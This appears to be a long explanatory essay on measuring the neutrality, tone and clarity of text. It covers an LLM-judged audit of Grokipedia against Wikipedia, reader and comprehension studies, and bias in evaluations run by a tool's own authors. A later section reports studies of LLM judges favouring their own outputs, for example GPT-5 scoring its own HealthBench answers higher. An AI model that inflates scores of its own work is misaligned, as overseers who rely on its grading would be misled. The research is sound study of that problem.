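An outside audit can avoid some of the conflict of interest. In October 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok. Musk had called Wikipedia "Wokepedia", and xAI presented Grokipedia as the more neutral alternative. In July 2026 three researchers at Ghent University published *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, which tests that claim.

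The researchers started with a list of people who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. They matched each politician with their party's scores on nine ideological dimensions, including economic policy, immigration, LGBT equality and populism. Political experts supplied the scores, so no language model decided who counted as right-wing. After the researchers dropped people without a suitable article in both encyclopedias, 1,394 pairs of articles remained.

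Four judges read every article and rated its stance towards the politician from −2 (strongly biased against) to +2 (strongly biased in favour), with 0 for neutral. The prompt defined neutrality along the lines of Wikipedia's NPOV policy. In this table, "size of bias" is the average distance from 0:

| Judge | Neutral, Grokipedia | Neutral, Wikipedia | Size of bias, Grokipedia | Size of bias, Wikipedia |
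|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.1% | 89.7% | 0.20 | 0.13 |

All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. They agreed much less on how much bias there was. Claude found some bias in about two-thirds of the Wikipedia articles, while DeepSeek found some in about a tenth. All four gave the same rating to only 24% of articles, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.403. Most disagreements were small, and the four ratings were within one point of each other for 88% of articles.

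The researchers then asked whether the ratings depended on a politician's ideology. They fitted this model separately to each encyclopedia:

rating = baseline + adjustment for the judge + sum of (weight × ideology score)

A dimension's weight is how much the average rating changes when a party's score on that dimension rises by one standard deviation and its other scores stay the same.

| Dimension | Weight, Grokipedia | Weight, Wikipedia |
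|---|---|---|
| Economically right-wing | +0.221 | −0.005 |
| Committed to political pluralism | +0.119 | +0.038 |
| Supports LGBT equality | −0.095 | +0.077 |
| Supports immigration | +0.026 | +0.036 |

The judges rated Grokipedia's articles as more favourable to economically right-wing politicians and less favourable to socially liberal ones. They rated Wikipedia's articles as slightly more favourable to supporters of LGBT equality and immigration, but economic ideology made no detectable difference there. This design combines the two definitions of neutrality, because the judges measure each article against a standard and the weights show whether the encyclopedia treats the two sides alike.

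The statistical model explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's. The researchers attribute this to ideology, but the figures also include the adjustments for the judges. Claude's adjustment is large for both encyclopedias, so ideology alone explains less than 22% and 6%.

### What Grok's verdict rules out

Grok didn't rate Grokipedia as more neutral than Wikipedia, so a strong preference for its own writing can't explain the result. The other three judges have no obvious reason to favour xAI or Wikipedia's volunteers.

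Grok may still have a milder preference for text like its own. Its average bias rating was only 11% higher for Grokipedia than for Wikipedia, compared with 34% for Claude, 48% for Mistral and 60% for DeepSeek. But Grok may just be worse at telling the two encyclopedias apart.

The researchers argue that because Grok rated its own output as biased, the bias must come from the articles, not the judges. That doesn't follow, because all four judges could share a bias. According to studies the audit cites, most leading models lean left of centre in published tests. Suppose a conservative minister's article gets 0 in Wikipedia and +1 in Grokipedia. If the judges share a slant that makes every article about a conservative look one point too favourable, the true ratings are −1 and 0, and Grokipedia has the neutral article.

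A shared slant of this kind would raise both ratings equally, so it would not change the difference between the articles. The audit is therefore good evidence that Grokipedia treats economically right-wing politicians more favourably than Wikipedia does. It is weaker evidence about which encyclopedia is closer to neutral, because that depends on where the judges place zero. OpenAI's reference answers raise the same problem.

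The judges may also find Wikipedia's style neutral because they learned from it. Removing the NPOV-based definition from the prompt left most ratings unchanged, but a model trained on Wikipedia may apply something like Wikipedia's policy even without that definition. Article length could also affect the ratings. Earlier studies found Grokipedia's articles much longer than Wikipedia's, and a longer article has more room for a loaded phrase. The researchers don't adjust for length.

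Agreement among the four judges is also weaker evidence than it seems if they make the same mistakes, as Kohli's panel of nine did. Adding a fifth model would do little to settle where zero lies on the scale. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet checked the ratings against people's, and they suggest having human annotators rate a sample. The most useful raters would come from both left and right and wouldn't know which encyclopedia each article came from. If both groups found Grokipedia's articles on conservative ministers too kind, a slant in the judges would be a much less likely explanation for the models' ratings.

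## What readers perceive and what they understand

The Ghent researchers suggested having people check the judges' ratings of Wikipedia and Grokipedia. Readers can report how a text strikes them or take a test on what it said, and these two kinds of evidence can conflict. For example, a patient may call a hospital's surgery leaflet clear and still not know when to stop eating before the operation.

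### How Americans perceive chatbots' political slant

To collect reports of the first kind, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models and showed Americans the answers without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) gives totals of 180,126 evaluations and 10,007 people, who each compared models head to head about 18 times. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views.

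Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that, on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models from seven. People perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which on average they couldn't distinguish from neutral.

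If "neutral" means that readers don't feel a text takes sides, a survey of readers measures neutrality directly, because the average reader's impression is the property itself. The main worries are then whether the sample resembles the real audience and whether people understood the question. The survey is only indirect evidence if "neutral" means "no stronger than the facts" or "compliant with Wikipedia's policy".

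An average can also hide disagreement, because equal slants in opposite directions cancel out. Separate results for Democrats and Republicans partly deal with this.

Findings about perceived slant also go out of date quickly. Hall describes a rerun of the survey, covering models released by late summer 2025, in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. This time people rated Grok as the most left-leaning model, rather than one of OpenAI's. Yet Grok 4 came second for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. The two results are compatible because Anthropic asked models to help each side in turn, while the survey asked them open questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. A model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean one way when asked an open question.

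Hall also reports that language models often rate political slant differently from the public. If the hospital defines neutrality by how patients react to a page, it can't assume an LLM judge will predict those reactions. Newer models may predict them better, but checking that would take another survey.

### When the audience is wrong

Readers can be mistaken about whether a text is fair. Patients who have heard that surgery is the only real cure may think an accurate leaflet in favour of physiotherapy is slanted. If the hospital rewrites the leaflet until they call it neutral, it will mislead them.

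Hall raises this objection to the survey too. Harrison quotes Hall's warning that neutrality is "not a panacea", since an answer may seem neutral without being correct, and vice versa. In Free Systems, Hall gives an example of excessive neutrality from early 2024, when Google's Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society and left it to each person to decide.

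The survey reduces this problem by focusing on questions about values. People can agree on the facts about the death penalty and still disagree about whether to keep it. The results therefore offer little evidence of how people would react to a blunt answer on a settled question. Hall and the other two researchers planned to study that next, and Hall thought a matter-of-fact tone might itself seem biased to people.

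When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less slant in the answers and rated their quality higher. These answers used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", and some also presented both sides properly, as one of Google's did on the death penalty. But an answer could open by calling the issue complex and then give arguments for only one side, and the survey wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from the wording and how much from the arguments.

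### People and a bias detector read the same news

Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025), in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, compared readers' impressions of news articles with an LLM judge's. They chose 11 articles by human writers and had GPT-4o edit each one and write its own article on the same topic. Six people rated the articles in random order, without knowing which ones GPT-4o had edited or written.

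The raters used five scales from −3 to 3. On the scales for race and gender, −3 meant hostility to a group and 3 meant support, such as quoting the people affected. Political bias ran from left to right, and tone from negative to positive. The fifth scale, perceived factuality, combined how truthful an article seemed with how well written it was and whether it cited sources.

Kaeberlein and Alikanhi also gave the articles to an automated detector, a language model with prompts adapted from an existing media-bias tool. The table shows how far the average human rating moved from the rating of the original articles, and how often the detector matched the human ratings.

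| Scale | Change after editing | Change when GPT-4o wrote the article | Detector matched people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial bias | +0.31 | +0.23 | 39% |
| Gender bias | +0.17 | −0.02 | 30% |
| Political bias | −0.01 | −0.11 | 21% |
| Tone | +0.05 | +0.49 | 18% |
| Perceived factuality | +0.30 | −0.41 | Not tested |

The detector did badly, especially on tone, where it rated most articles lower than people did. It gave the same rating to an article that dismissed sexism and racism as fictional and to one that explained why both are wrong. But the percentages seem to count only exact matches. The paper also doesn't report how often one person's ratings matched the others', so it is unclear how much better a seventh reader would have done.

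Kaeberlein and Alikanhi's detector called almost every neutral article left-leaning but was fairly accurate on right-leaning articles. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that other models also frequently labeled neutral articles left-leaning. However, the models in this later study correctly identified only 2.0% of "Far Right" content, compared with 19.2% of "Far Left" content. The judges in both studies misplaced the neutral point, a problem that also limited the audit of Grokipedia.

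Low ratings tended to rise and high ones to fall, so Kaeberlein and Alikanhi conclude that GPT-4o pulled articles towards neutrality. Chance could produce some of this pattern. If six people happen to rate an article unusually low, their ratings of any second version will probably be less extreme. Most of the shifts were also too small or too variable to be statistically significant with so few articles.

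The paper's most interesting argument is that a measured tone can make misinformation more convincing. Raters judged articles with a more positive tone to be more factual, and GPT-4o's edits raised perceived factuality on average. But the evidence is thin, because the increase after editing wasn't statistically significant, the top of the tone scale meant enthusiasm rather than restraint, and nobody tested whether readers believed more false claims.

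The argument is still plausible and matters to anyone who uses a judge to score tone. Suppose the hospital has no evidence that its results are better than average. An LLM judge would probably give a poor score to "Eastfield is the finest clinic on earth" and a much better one to "Eastfield's results compare favourably with those of larger centres". Patients are more likely to believe the second sentence, so a writer who follows the judge's scores may mislead more of them.

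### Summaries that seemed simple but taught less

Comprehension tests can show whether readers who find a text clear have understood it. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) started with 50 biomedical abstracts, each with a human-written plain-language summary. GPT-4 wrote six more summaries of each abstract, with instructions that stressed different qualities, such as simplicity or coherence.

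They recruited 150 people in the United States with no medical training. Each participant read a summary and answered three multiple-choice questions about why the researchers did the study, how they did it and what they found. Participants also rated the summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities and, with the text hidden, wrote down what they remembered. The team analysed 1,346 complete responses.

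| Measure | GPT-4's summaries compared with the human-written ones |
|---|---|
| Three readability formulas | Easier |
| Readers' ratings of simplicity | No significant difference |
| Multiple-choice questions | Fewer correct answers |
| Amount remembered | No significant difference |

The formulas favoured GPT-4's summaries, readers' ratings favoured neither kind, and the multiple-choice questions favoured the human writers' summaries. The summaries GPT-4 wrote when told to write simply got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

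Still, among the 459 responses that passed the strictest quality checks, a simplicity rating one standard deviation higher went with a test score about 0.037 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a ninth of a question on a three-question test. QAEval, an automated measure that generates questions from a reference text and checks whether a program can find the answers in the summary, predicted scores about as well (0.039). The other nine automated measures did not significantly predict test scores, but none of the ten was an LLM judge prompted to rate clarity.

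The human-written summaries were also the shortest, which may have helped readers find the answers. Self-described experts did worst on the questions. Guo and colleagues suspect overconfidence, but the online survey was paid and excluded people with medical training, so some of these "experts" may have been clicking through quickly.

### A newer model and a different result

*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found better comprehension with a newer model. In the study, 50 people without medical training each read six health summaries. Experts had written the first three. For the other three, each participant asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions, and the chatbot then wrote a summary for that person.

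The average comprehension score was 9.03 with the experts' summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones. Of the 50 participants, 27 did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse. Ratings rose too, from 4.21 to 4.50 out of 5 for simplicity. The study can't show that the summaries themselves caused the improvement, because participants may have learned something from the conversation before they read the personalised summaries. Everyone also read the experts' summaries first, so practice may have helped.

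Chan and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's ratings and their test scores (0.08 at most). They conclude that perceived quality doesn't reflect understanding, but the data don't support a conclusion that broad. The correlation seems to compare the 50 participants with one another, so it shows that generous raters didn't score higher, but not whether people better understood the summaries that seemed clearer to them. With 50 people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.08 is also wide, from about −0.20 to 0.35, so the result doesn't rule out a relationship as weak as the one Guo and colleagues found. Many perfect scores on the personalised summaries would have made any relationship harder to detect.

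### Text that an LLM judge helped to improve

The best evidence in favour of LLM judges of clarity comes from a study by Google of its own system. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, used one Gemini model to simplify texts and two more as judges. One judge scored readability from 1 to 10, with a prompt that the team had tuned to match people's ratings. The other looked for lost, added or distorted information. Another model kept revising the simplifier's prompt to raise this total:

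prompt score = average readability − average error score

After 824 rounds, the team stopped and tested the result on 4,563 people. It randomly assigned them to read original or simplified texts on subjects such as law, finance and medicine, then asked two multiple-choice questions about each text. Accuracy rose from 44.3% with the originals to 48.2% with the simplified versions. The gain was much larger for biomedical articles, at 14.6 percentage points, and it persisted when people couldn't look back at the text.

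The judges evidently rewarded at least some changes that help readers. But the study tested the system as a whole, and it doesn't report whether the texts with the largest gains in judged readability also had the largest gains in comprehension. It also didn't compare the system with a simplifier tuned on a readability formula.

Readers' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. The study lists gains in accuracy of 3.5 to 14.6 points for four subjects. The overall gain was only 3.9 points, so the other two subjects, biology and literature, must have gained roughly nothing on average. Yet readers of simplified texts on both subjects were significantly more confident in their answers. A hospital that asked patients only whether they felt sure of their instructions could miss those who felt sure but had misunderstood them.

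### Judges and formulas beside readers' behaviour

LLM judges predict how people will rate a text's readability. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) compared automated measures with human judgments on five datasets. The strength of the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.73 for an LLM judge given no worked examples, and from 0.15 to 0.58 for one of the Flesch formulas, which correlated more weakly than the judge on every dataset.

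Strong agreement with ratings doesn't guarantee agreement with test scores. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with readers' ratings, and the ratings have a correlation of 0.2 with comprehension. The correlation between the judge and comprehension must then lie in this range:

0.7 × 0.2 ± √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.2²)) = 0.14 ± 0.70

It could be as high as 0.84 or as low as −0.56, so the hospital would have to measure it.

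LLM judges and readability formulas can disagree about whether writing is improving. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) had six open models rate the abstracts of papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, from 1987 to 2024. The models' ratings were roughly flat until 2022 and then rose sharply, while the traditional formulas showed readability declining. The paper suggests that the judges are responding to the surface polish that AI writing assistants give a text. The timing fits that explanation, but the abstracts may also have become clearer in ways that formulas can't detect. Testing how well readers understand abstracts from before and after 2022 would help settle the question.

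Eye movements offer a third kind of reader evidence, which depends neither on opinions nor on test questions. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, analysed recordings of 638 adults reading paragraphs from news articles. Each person saw either the original paragraph or a version that teachers had simplified. Longer pauses on words, fewer skipped words and more backward jumps all indicate harder reading. For each readability measure, the researchers calculated

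quality of the measure = correlation between (change in its score) and (change in reading ease)

The test compares two versions of the same paragraph, so a measure can't score well just by detecting that some topics are harder than others. Most formulas and all six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, predicted the changes poorly. Simple properties of the words, such as their length and how predictable they were in context, usually did as well or better. Noise in the recordings can't fully explain the language models' poor results, because the same noise affected the simpler measures.

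Readers can find a text easy to read without understanding it. For example, a patient may read "Stay nil from six" without difficulty and not realize that it means to stop eating.

### What the hospital can test

Comprehension tests give the hospital evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the leaflet. If 18 of 20 patients who read one version know when to stop eating, but only 11 of 20 who read another do, the first version worked better for those patients on that question, even if an LLM judge and every editor preferred the second.

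Someone still has to choose the questions. When medical annotators in Chan and colleagues' study picked the best comprehension questions for ten shared abstracts, their choices overlapped by only about 41%. The hospital can make the choice easier by starting with what patients need to do, such as when to stop eating and whom to call if they have a fever.

Tone has no equally direct test. The hospital could ask patients how a letter about a missed appointment came across to them. It could also send two versions at random and count how many patients rebook after each. But a threatening letter might get more patients to rebook than a kind one, so the count measures whether the letter worked, not whether its tone was right.

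The hospital can partly test neutrality if it defines it as "no stronger than the facts". The manager could show some patients the clinic sentence with "pioneering" and others the sentence without it, then ask both groups whether Eastfield has fewer complications than other hospitals. If its record is average and the word makes more patients answer yes, the sentence has misled them. That result would count against the nurse's view that the word is harmless because it is factual. It wouldn't affect the newspaper editor's objection to the praise itself.

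## Why evaluations by a tool's authors favour the tool

Suppose the hospital's web manager uses a detailed prompt and a word list to build a checker for promotional wording. The manager then compares it with simply asking a language model whether a page is neutral, running both on some hospital pages and counting the good and bad flags. This is an author-run evaluation, a test designed, run or scored by the people who made the tool. Even if the manager is honest, the result can make the checker look better than it is.

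### Five decisions that can tilt the test

The manager first has to choose which fault to count, and someone who has spent weeks teaching a checker to find praise will probably choose praise. The plain prompt then gets no credit for flagging "All of its knee patients go home within two days" as an exaggeration.

The manager then picks the pages, and the obvious choices are those that inspired the checker. In *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013) describe a version of this problem, which they call perhaps the subtlest of all. Researchers improve a method by trial and error on the data they have, so it ends up fitting those data unusually well.

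A tool's authors also usually tune it more than the alternatives they compare it with. The manager may have revised the checker thirty times and written the rival prompt once. The manager looks for a bug when the checker misses "world-class", but treats the same miss by the plain prompt as a limitation of plain prompts.

Scoring gives the manager more room to favour the checker. Suppose the checker and the plain prompt each raise 40 flags, of which 20 are clearly right, 10 are clearly wrong and 10 are debatable. The manager knows why the checker flags "pioneering", and accepts 7 of its debatable flags but only 4 of the plain prompt's. The checker is now right on 27 of 40 flags (67.5%) and the plain prompt on 24 of 40 (60%). The whole difference comes from the debatable flags, and the manager could defend each of those 20 decisions.

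Finally, the manager decides when to stop. Suppose ten versions of the checker would each be right on 70% of sentences in the long run, and the manager tests each on 100 sentences. The typical chance error in each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

The best of ten independent scores is, on average, about 1.5 standard errors above the true level, so the winning version will seem to be right about 77% of the time. The inflation is smaller if the versions make similar mistakes, as versions of one prompt usually do. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a consistent upward bias of this kind when testers tuned language-model systems and reported the winner's score. Testers also inflate the score if they stop testing as soon as the checker moves ahead.

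An outsider could correct much of this bias for a spelling checker by running both tools on new pages and counting the errors with a dictionary. To test neutrality, the outsider has to recruit raters first. An outsider who objects to the criterion can offer only another reasonable reading of "neutral", and one who rescores the debatable flags can offer only a second opinion. If the plain prompt used for comparison did badly, it may be a weak prompt, or its results may reflect a different meaning of "neutral".

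### What happens when other people repeat the comparison

Boulesteix and colleagues surveyed 55 papers, published in seven journals, that compared ways of sorting data into categories. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none concluded that its method was worse than the existing ones. The other 12 only compared existing methods, and 5 of them found no method clearly better than the others.

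This doesn't show that any particular test was unfair, because researchers may abandon methods that fail. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams with the same bad idea. Eight see it fail and publish nothing, one gets a lucky result, and one adjusts the method until it seems to work, so readers see only the two apparent successes.

Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, got closer to measuring the bias. They studied methods for cleaning data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. For each pair of methods, they compared the result in the paper that introduced the newer method with the results in later papers by people who had developed neither.

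| Newer method did better in | Paper introducing it | Later papers by others |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 94.7% of 19 comparisons | 64.3% of 77 |
| Separate tests within papers | 83.2% of 164 | 61.2% of 667 |

The newer methods still won more than half of the later comparisons, so many of them were probably real improvements. But their advantage was much smaller than in their authors' own papers. General progress can't explain the drop, because both columns cover the same pairs of methods.

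Some of the drop would occur even if every author ran a fair test, because a method that does well by chance in its first test is more likely to be published. The person who extracted the results also knew which papers introduced a method, and had to interpret some unclear graphs. Buchka and colleagues recorded only which method won, not by how much, and couldn't calculate confidence intervals because the comparisons overlapped. The gap of 30 points between whole papers is therefore a rough estimate.

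The method a new tool is compared with can matter as much as the data it is tested on. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) audited research on SMOTE, a technique that helps a program learn a rare category by creating artificial examples of it. New methods beat SMOTE in 79.0% of the comparisons in their authors' own papers, excluding ties. Independent studies found that the gains shrank when researchers used a strong learning program and adjusted its threshold for assigning the rare category.

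A bare prompt is a similarly weak baseline for a writing tool. In Ahamed and colleagues' test, a slightly longer prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy by 16 points, so a checker that beat the bare prompt by only 10 points would have been less accurate than the model with the longer prompt.

Researchers in some fields often compare new methods with weak rivals. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers that said machine learning solved a type of equation faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the researchers understated how well the standard methods perform. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026), which covers methods for choosing the most useful variables in a dataset, found that new methods win less often in papers that use more datasets or more rivals. It adds that the choice of rivals is hard to call unethical,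 because researchers always have some reason for leaving one out.

These studies don't cover writing tools. The bias probably runs in the same direction there, because authors make the same decisions, but its size could be quite different. A tone checker has no answer key, so its authors have more freedom in scoring, but a prompt has fewer settings to adjust than a program for processing DNA data.

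### Participants who prefer the interviewer's device

The manager could ask colleagues to do the scoring, but they may want to please the manager. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this kind of bias in *"Yours is Better!"* (2012) with 450 men in Bangalore, India, who were either university students or auto rickshaw drivers.

In the first experiment, an interviewer showed each of 200 men the same music video on two identical phones. She said she was trying to improve video players and that one phone used "my new player". She then asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same. Only 56 men correctly said they looked the same. Of the rest, 103 preferred the video on the phone said to have her player, about 2.5 times as many as the 41 who preferred the other.

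The ratio was highest, at 5 to 1, when a foreign interviewer spoke to drivers through a translator. It was lowest, at 1.7 to 1, when a local interviewer spoke to students. With 50 men in each group, the differences between groups could be due to chance.

In the second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. Of 50 drivers, 4 preferred the worse video when the interviewer didn't link herself to either phone, compared with 27 of 50 when the foreign interviewer said it was hers. Among students, the number who preferred it rose from 1 to 10 out of 50.

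Participants often gave detailed reasons. One student who had watched two identical videos said the interviewer's player had a better frame rate. Dell and colleagues think such people sincerely saw a difference, so asking for honesty or for an explanation wouldn't remove the bias. But the interviewer had also called her player new, and some people may have expected a new product to be better without wanting to please anyone.

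The finding is relevant when developers interview people about a writing tool they built, as LintMe's developers did with eleven users. The ratios don't carry over, because Dell and colleagues used interviews of two or three minutes, often with a large difference in social status. A software engineer who tries a linter for an hour may be harder to sway. But most students resisted the bias when one video was obviously worse, which suggests that it has most influence when the difference is hard to see. Two neutral-sounding versions of a paragraph are usually much harder to tell apart than a sharp video and a blurred one.

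### When a judge scores its own text

To avoid people's loyalties, the manager might ask a language model to do the scoring. If Claude wrote some of the leaflets and also judges them, self-preference can affect the scores. This is a model's tendency to rate its own text, or text like its own, above equally good text. Self-preference is separate from author bias. It can distort a test even when the person running it has no stake in the result, and replacing the judge wouldn't correct bias in the manager's choice of pages or rival.

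Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own text may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that strong models favoured their own answers mostly because those answers were right. But when strong models were wrong, they favoured themselves more often than weaker models did. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes measuring self-preference as the difference between a judge's scores for its own answers and "gold" scores that stand in for the answers' real quality.

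Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that can't answer a question may also be bad at recognising wrong answers to it, whoever wrote them. To control for this, they took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two and replaced it with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If a judge picks its own bad answer 40% of the time and the other model's bad answer 36% of the time, only the 4-point difference can be self-preference.

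In 37,448 comparisons, only about 10% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured remained after this correction. More remained on open-ended tasks, about a fifth for following instructions and a third for truthfulness. These figures are less certain because other language models decided which answers were worse on those tasks. Also, most of the judges were models from 2024 or earlier.

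Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference with writing style removed. Ten models each chose 20 sentences from a fixed list of 200 as ingredients for a story, then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. The researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. The remaining eight showed no overall preference for their own selections.

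The researchers then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Judges scored selections labelled as their own 0.43 points higher, whoever had made them. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for overall quality by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility. These results are a good reason for the manager to remove the model's name before asking for a score. The experiment without labels can't show whether judges favour their own prose, because it gave them no prose to recognise.

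Models can favour their own answers even when they grade with a detailed rubric. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models to pass or fail answers on one criterion at a time. On HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the verdicts of a panel of other models would predict, after adjusting for its general strictness. This self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication, which are close to tone, than on criteria about accuracy. The Llama models showed no self-preference on HealthBench.

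The reference verdicts came from models, so GPT-5 may have been right about some of its extra points. But Pombal and colleagues also found self-preference in many judges on programming tasks, where software could check the answers. On a third test, with checkable instructions, a majority vote of five judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

These results are consistent if self-preference is usually smaller than it appears in the raw figures, varies between models and grows when the criterion is subjective. A bias of 4.6 points could easily determine which of two good leaflets scores higher, but it wouldn't explain a 30-point gap.

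### The case for testing your own tool

Authors still have to test their own tools, because usually nobody else will do it first. The hospital's manager could wait for an independent study of the checker, but there might never be one. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* makes such testing its first rule, and tells authors to compare a new method with any existing competitors.

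A tool's authors also know how to set it up. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) put programs that learn from linked database tables through the same standard test. One of them, RelGNN, did worse than in its authors' own paper. The researchers think this is largely because the test allowed too little tuning for a program with so many settings, though they also rewrote the program, which may have introduced differences. An outsider who ran the hospital's checker with the wrong word list would similarly underrate it.

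People who build a tool often know where it fails, and some say so. QURI warned about false alarms when it launched RoastMyPost, and OpenAI disclosed that its reference answers lost marks in its own bias test. Such an admission is stronger evidence than a favourable score, because the authors had no incentive to exaggerate the fault.

Neutral studies have weaknesses too. In Boulesteix and colleagues' survey, the papers that only compared existing methods used a median of five datasets, which is probably too few. Their authors can have favourites. Boulesteix and colleagues suggest treating a comparison by a method's own authors as an illustration that the method is promising, and leaving the ranking to other teams. That seems right for writing tools, as long as other teams do the ranking.

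### What each remedy removes

*Experiments in Computing* proposes that researchers shouldn't be able to favour their own system through their choice of rival system, data, criteria or settings. Authors can give up much of their control over these choices and still run the test.

| Remedy | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Blind scoring | Leniency towards a familiar tool, and the wish to please its maker | Clues in the output about which tool produced it |
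| Criteria fixed in advance | Rules that change after the results come in | A criterion that suits the tool |
| Equal tuning effort | An advantage gained by neglecting the rival | Differences in skill, or in how much tuning a tool needs |
| Texts chosen by others | Convenient pages, and pages the tool already fits | A sample unlike the pages that users have |
| Released outputs | The authors' final say on debatable flags | Versions and texts that the authors never released |
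| Independent replication | The authors' control of the whole test | The new team's mistakes and preferences |

Blind scoring is difficult because a linter's underlined phrases are easy to tell apart from a chatbot's paragraph of comments. Both would have to be rewritten in one format, perhaps a quoted phrase and a one-line complaint. Someone other than the manager should do this, because a manager who favours one tool could make its vague complaints sound sensible.

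Before seeing any flags, the manager has to write down how to score the hard cases, for example by counting "pioneering" as praise even when it is true. The manager should also set down in advance how many pages the test will use and which score will be the main result, so that they can't stop when the tool is doing well or switch to a measure that favours it.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises researchers to tune the rival method at least as carefully as their own and to state how much tuning each received. The manager could allow ten revisions of each prompt on 50 practice pages, then run both final versions once on new pages. Using new pages also removes the inflation in scores that comes from picking the best of ten versions, so the checker that scored 77% would probably fall back to about 70%.

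Building a good rival method now takes little effort. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 made one attempt to write a simple program for each of 36 published prediction tasks. On 12 of them, its program did at least as well as the more complex method in the original paper. The manager could ask a model to write the best short prompt for finding promotional language, and use that prompt instead of "Is this page neutral?".

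Another hospital could choose the pages, ideally by drawing them at random from its own website. This would test whether the checker works on writing the manager has never seen, but a children's hospital, for example, might use a warmer style than Eastfield does, which could make the checker look worse than it is.

Publishing the outputs is especially useful when there is no single right answer. If the manager publishes every page, flag and score, a reader who agrees with the nurse can rescore the flags by the criterion "no stronger than the facts" and see whether the checker still wins. If it wins under both criteria, the manager's choice between them didn't decide the result.

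Independent replication covers the most stages, but a failed replication needs careful interpretation. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeated the tests of five methods for making language models more accurate. None fully reproduced its published results, although three followed a similar trend. For one of the other two, the replication team ran only a tenth of the original training, so their result is weak evidence about the full method. The team wrote to all five original research groups about discrepancies between the papers and the released materials, but only one group had replied by the time the replication was published. A second hospital that repeats the manager's test should ask how to set up the checker, but choose its own pages and raters.

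## A small comparison of a rule-based checker with language models

Mynampaty and colleagues developed LintMe, a linter for software projects' introductory pages (READMEs), and ran a test much like the one the hospital's web manager had in mind. They wanted to know whether pasting a README into a chatbot, which people in their user study described as common practice, would give the same help. LintMe flagged 25.4 problems per README on average, while the language models flagged fewer than 10. This difference is weak evidence about which method judges a text better.

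### What the developers did

They chose five READMEs that differ in style. The one for Vega-Lite, a visualization library, has images and nested sections, while the one for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, is simpler but dense with text. MDAST's is a long technical specification. The one for Pandas, a data-analysis library, is short and built around examples, and the one for Docker, a tool for packaging software, is mostly commands.

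Four language models, including GPT-5, reviewed each README with two prompts. Both prompts told the model to act as an experienced software developer and technical writer and to list improvements without rewriting the README. The open prompt left the model to use its own judgment. The other gave LintMe's rules in plain language and told the model to apply only those rules and leave out any that required no change. The developers ran each combination three times, for a total of 120 reviews (5 READMEs × 4 models × 2 prompts × 3 runs).

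One developer matched the models' suggestions to LintMe's rules, then discussed and checked the matches with a colleague.

| Method | Average flags per README |
|---|---|
| LintMe | 25.4 |
| Open prompt | 9.6 |
| Prompt with LintMe's rules | 7.25 |

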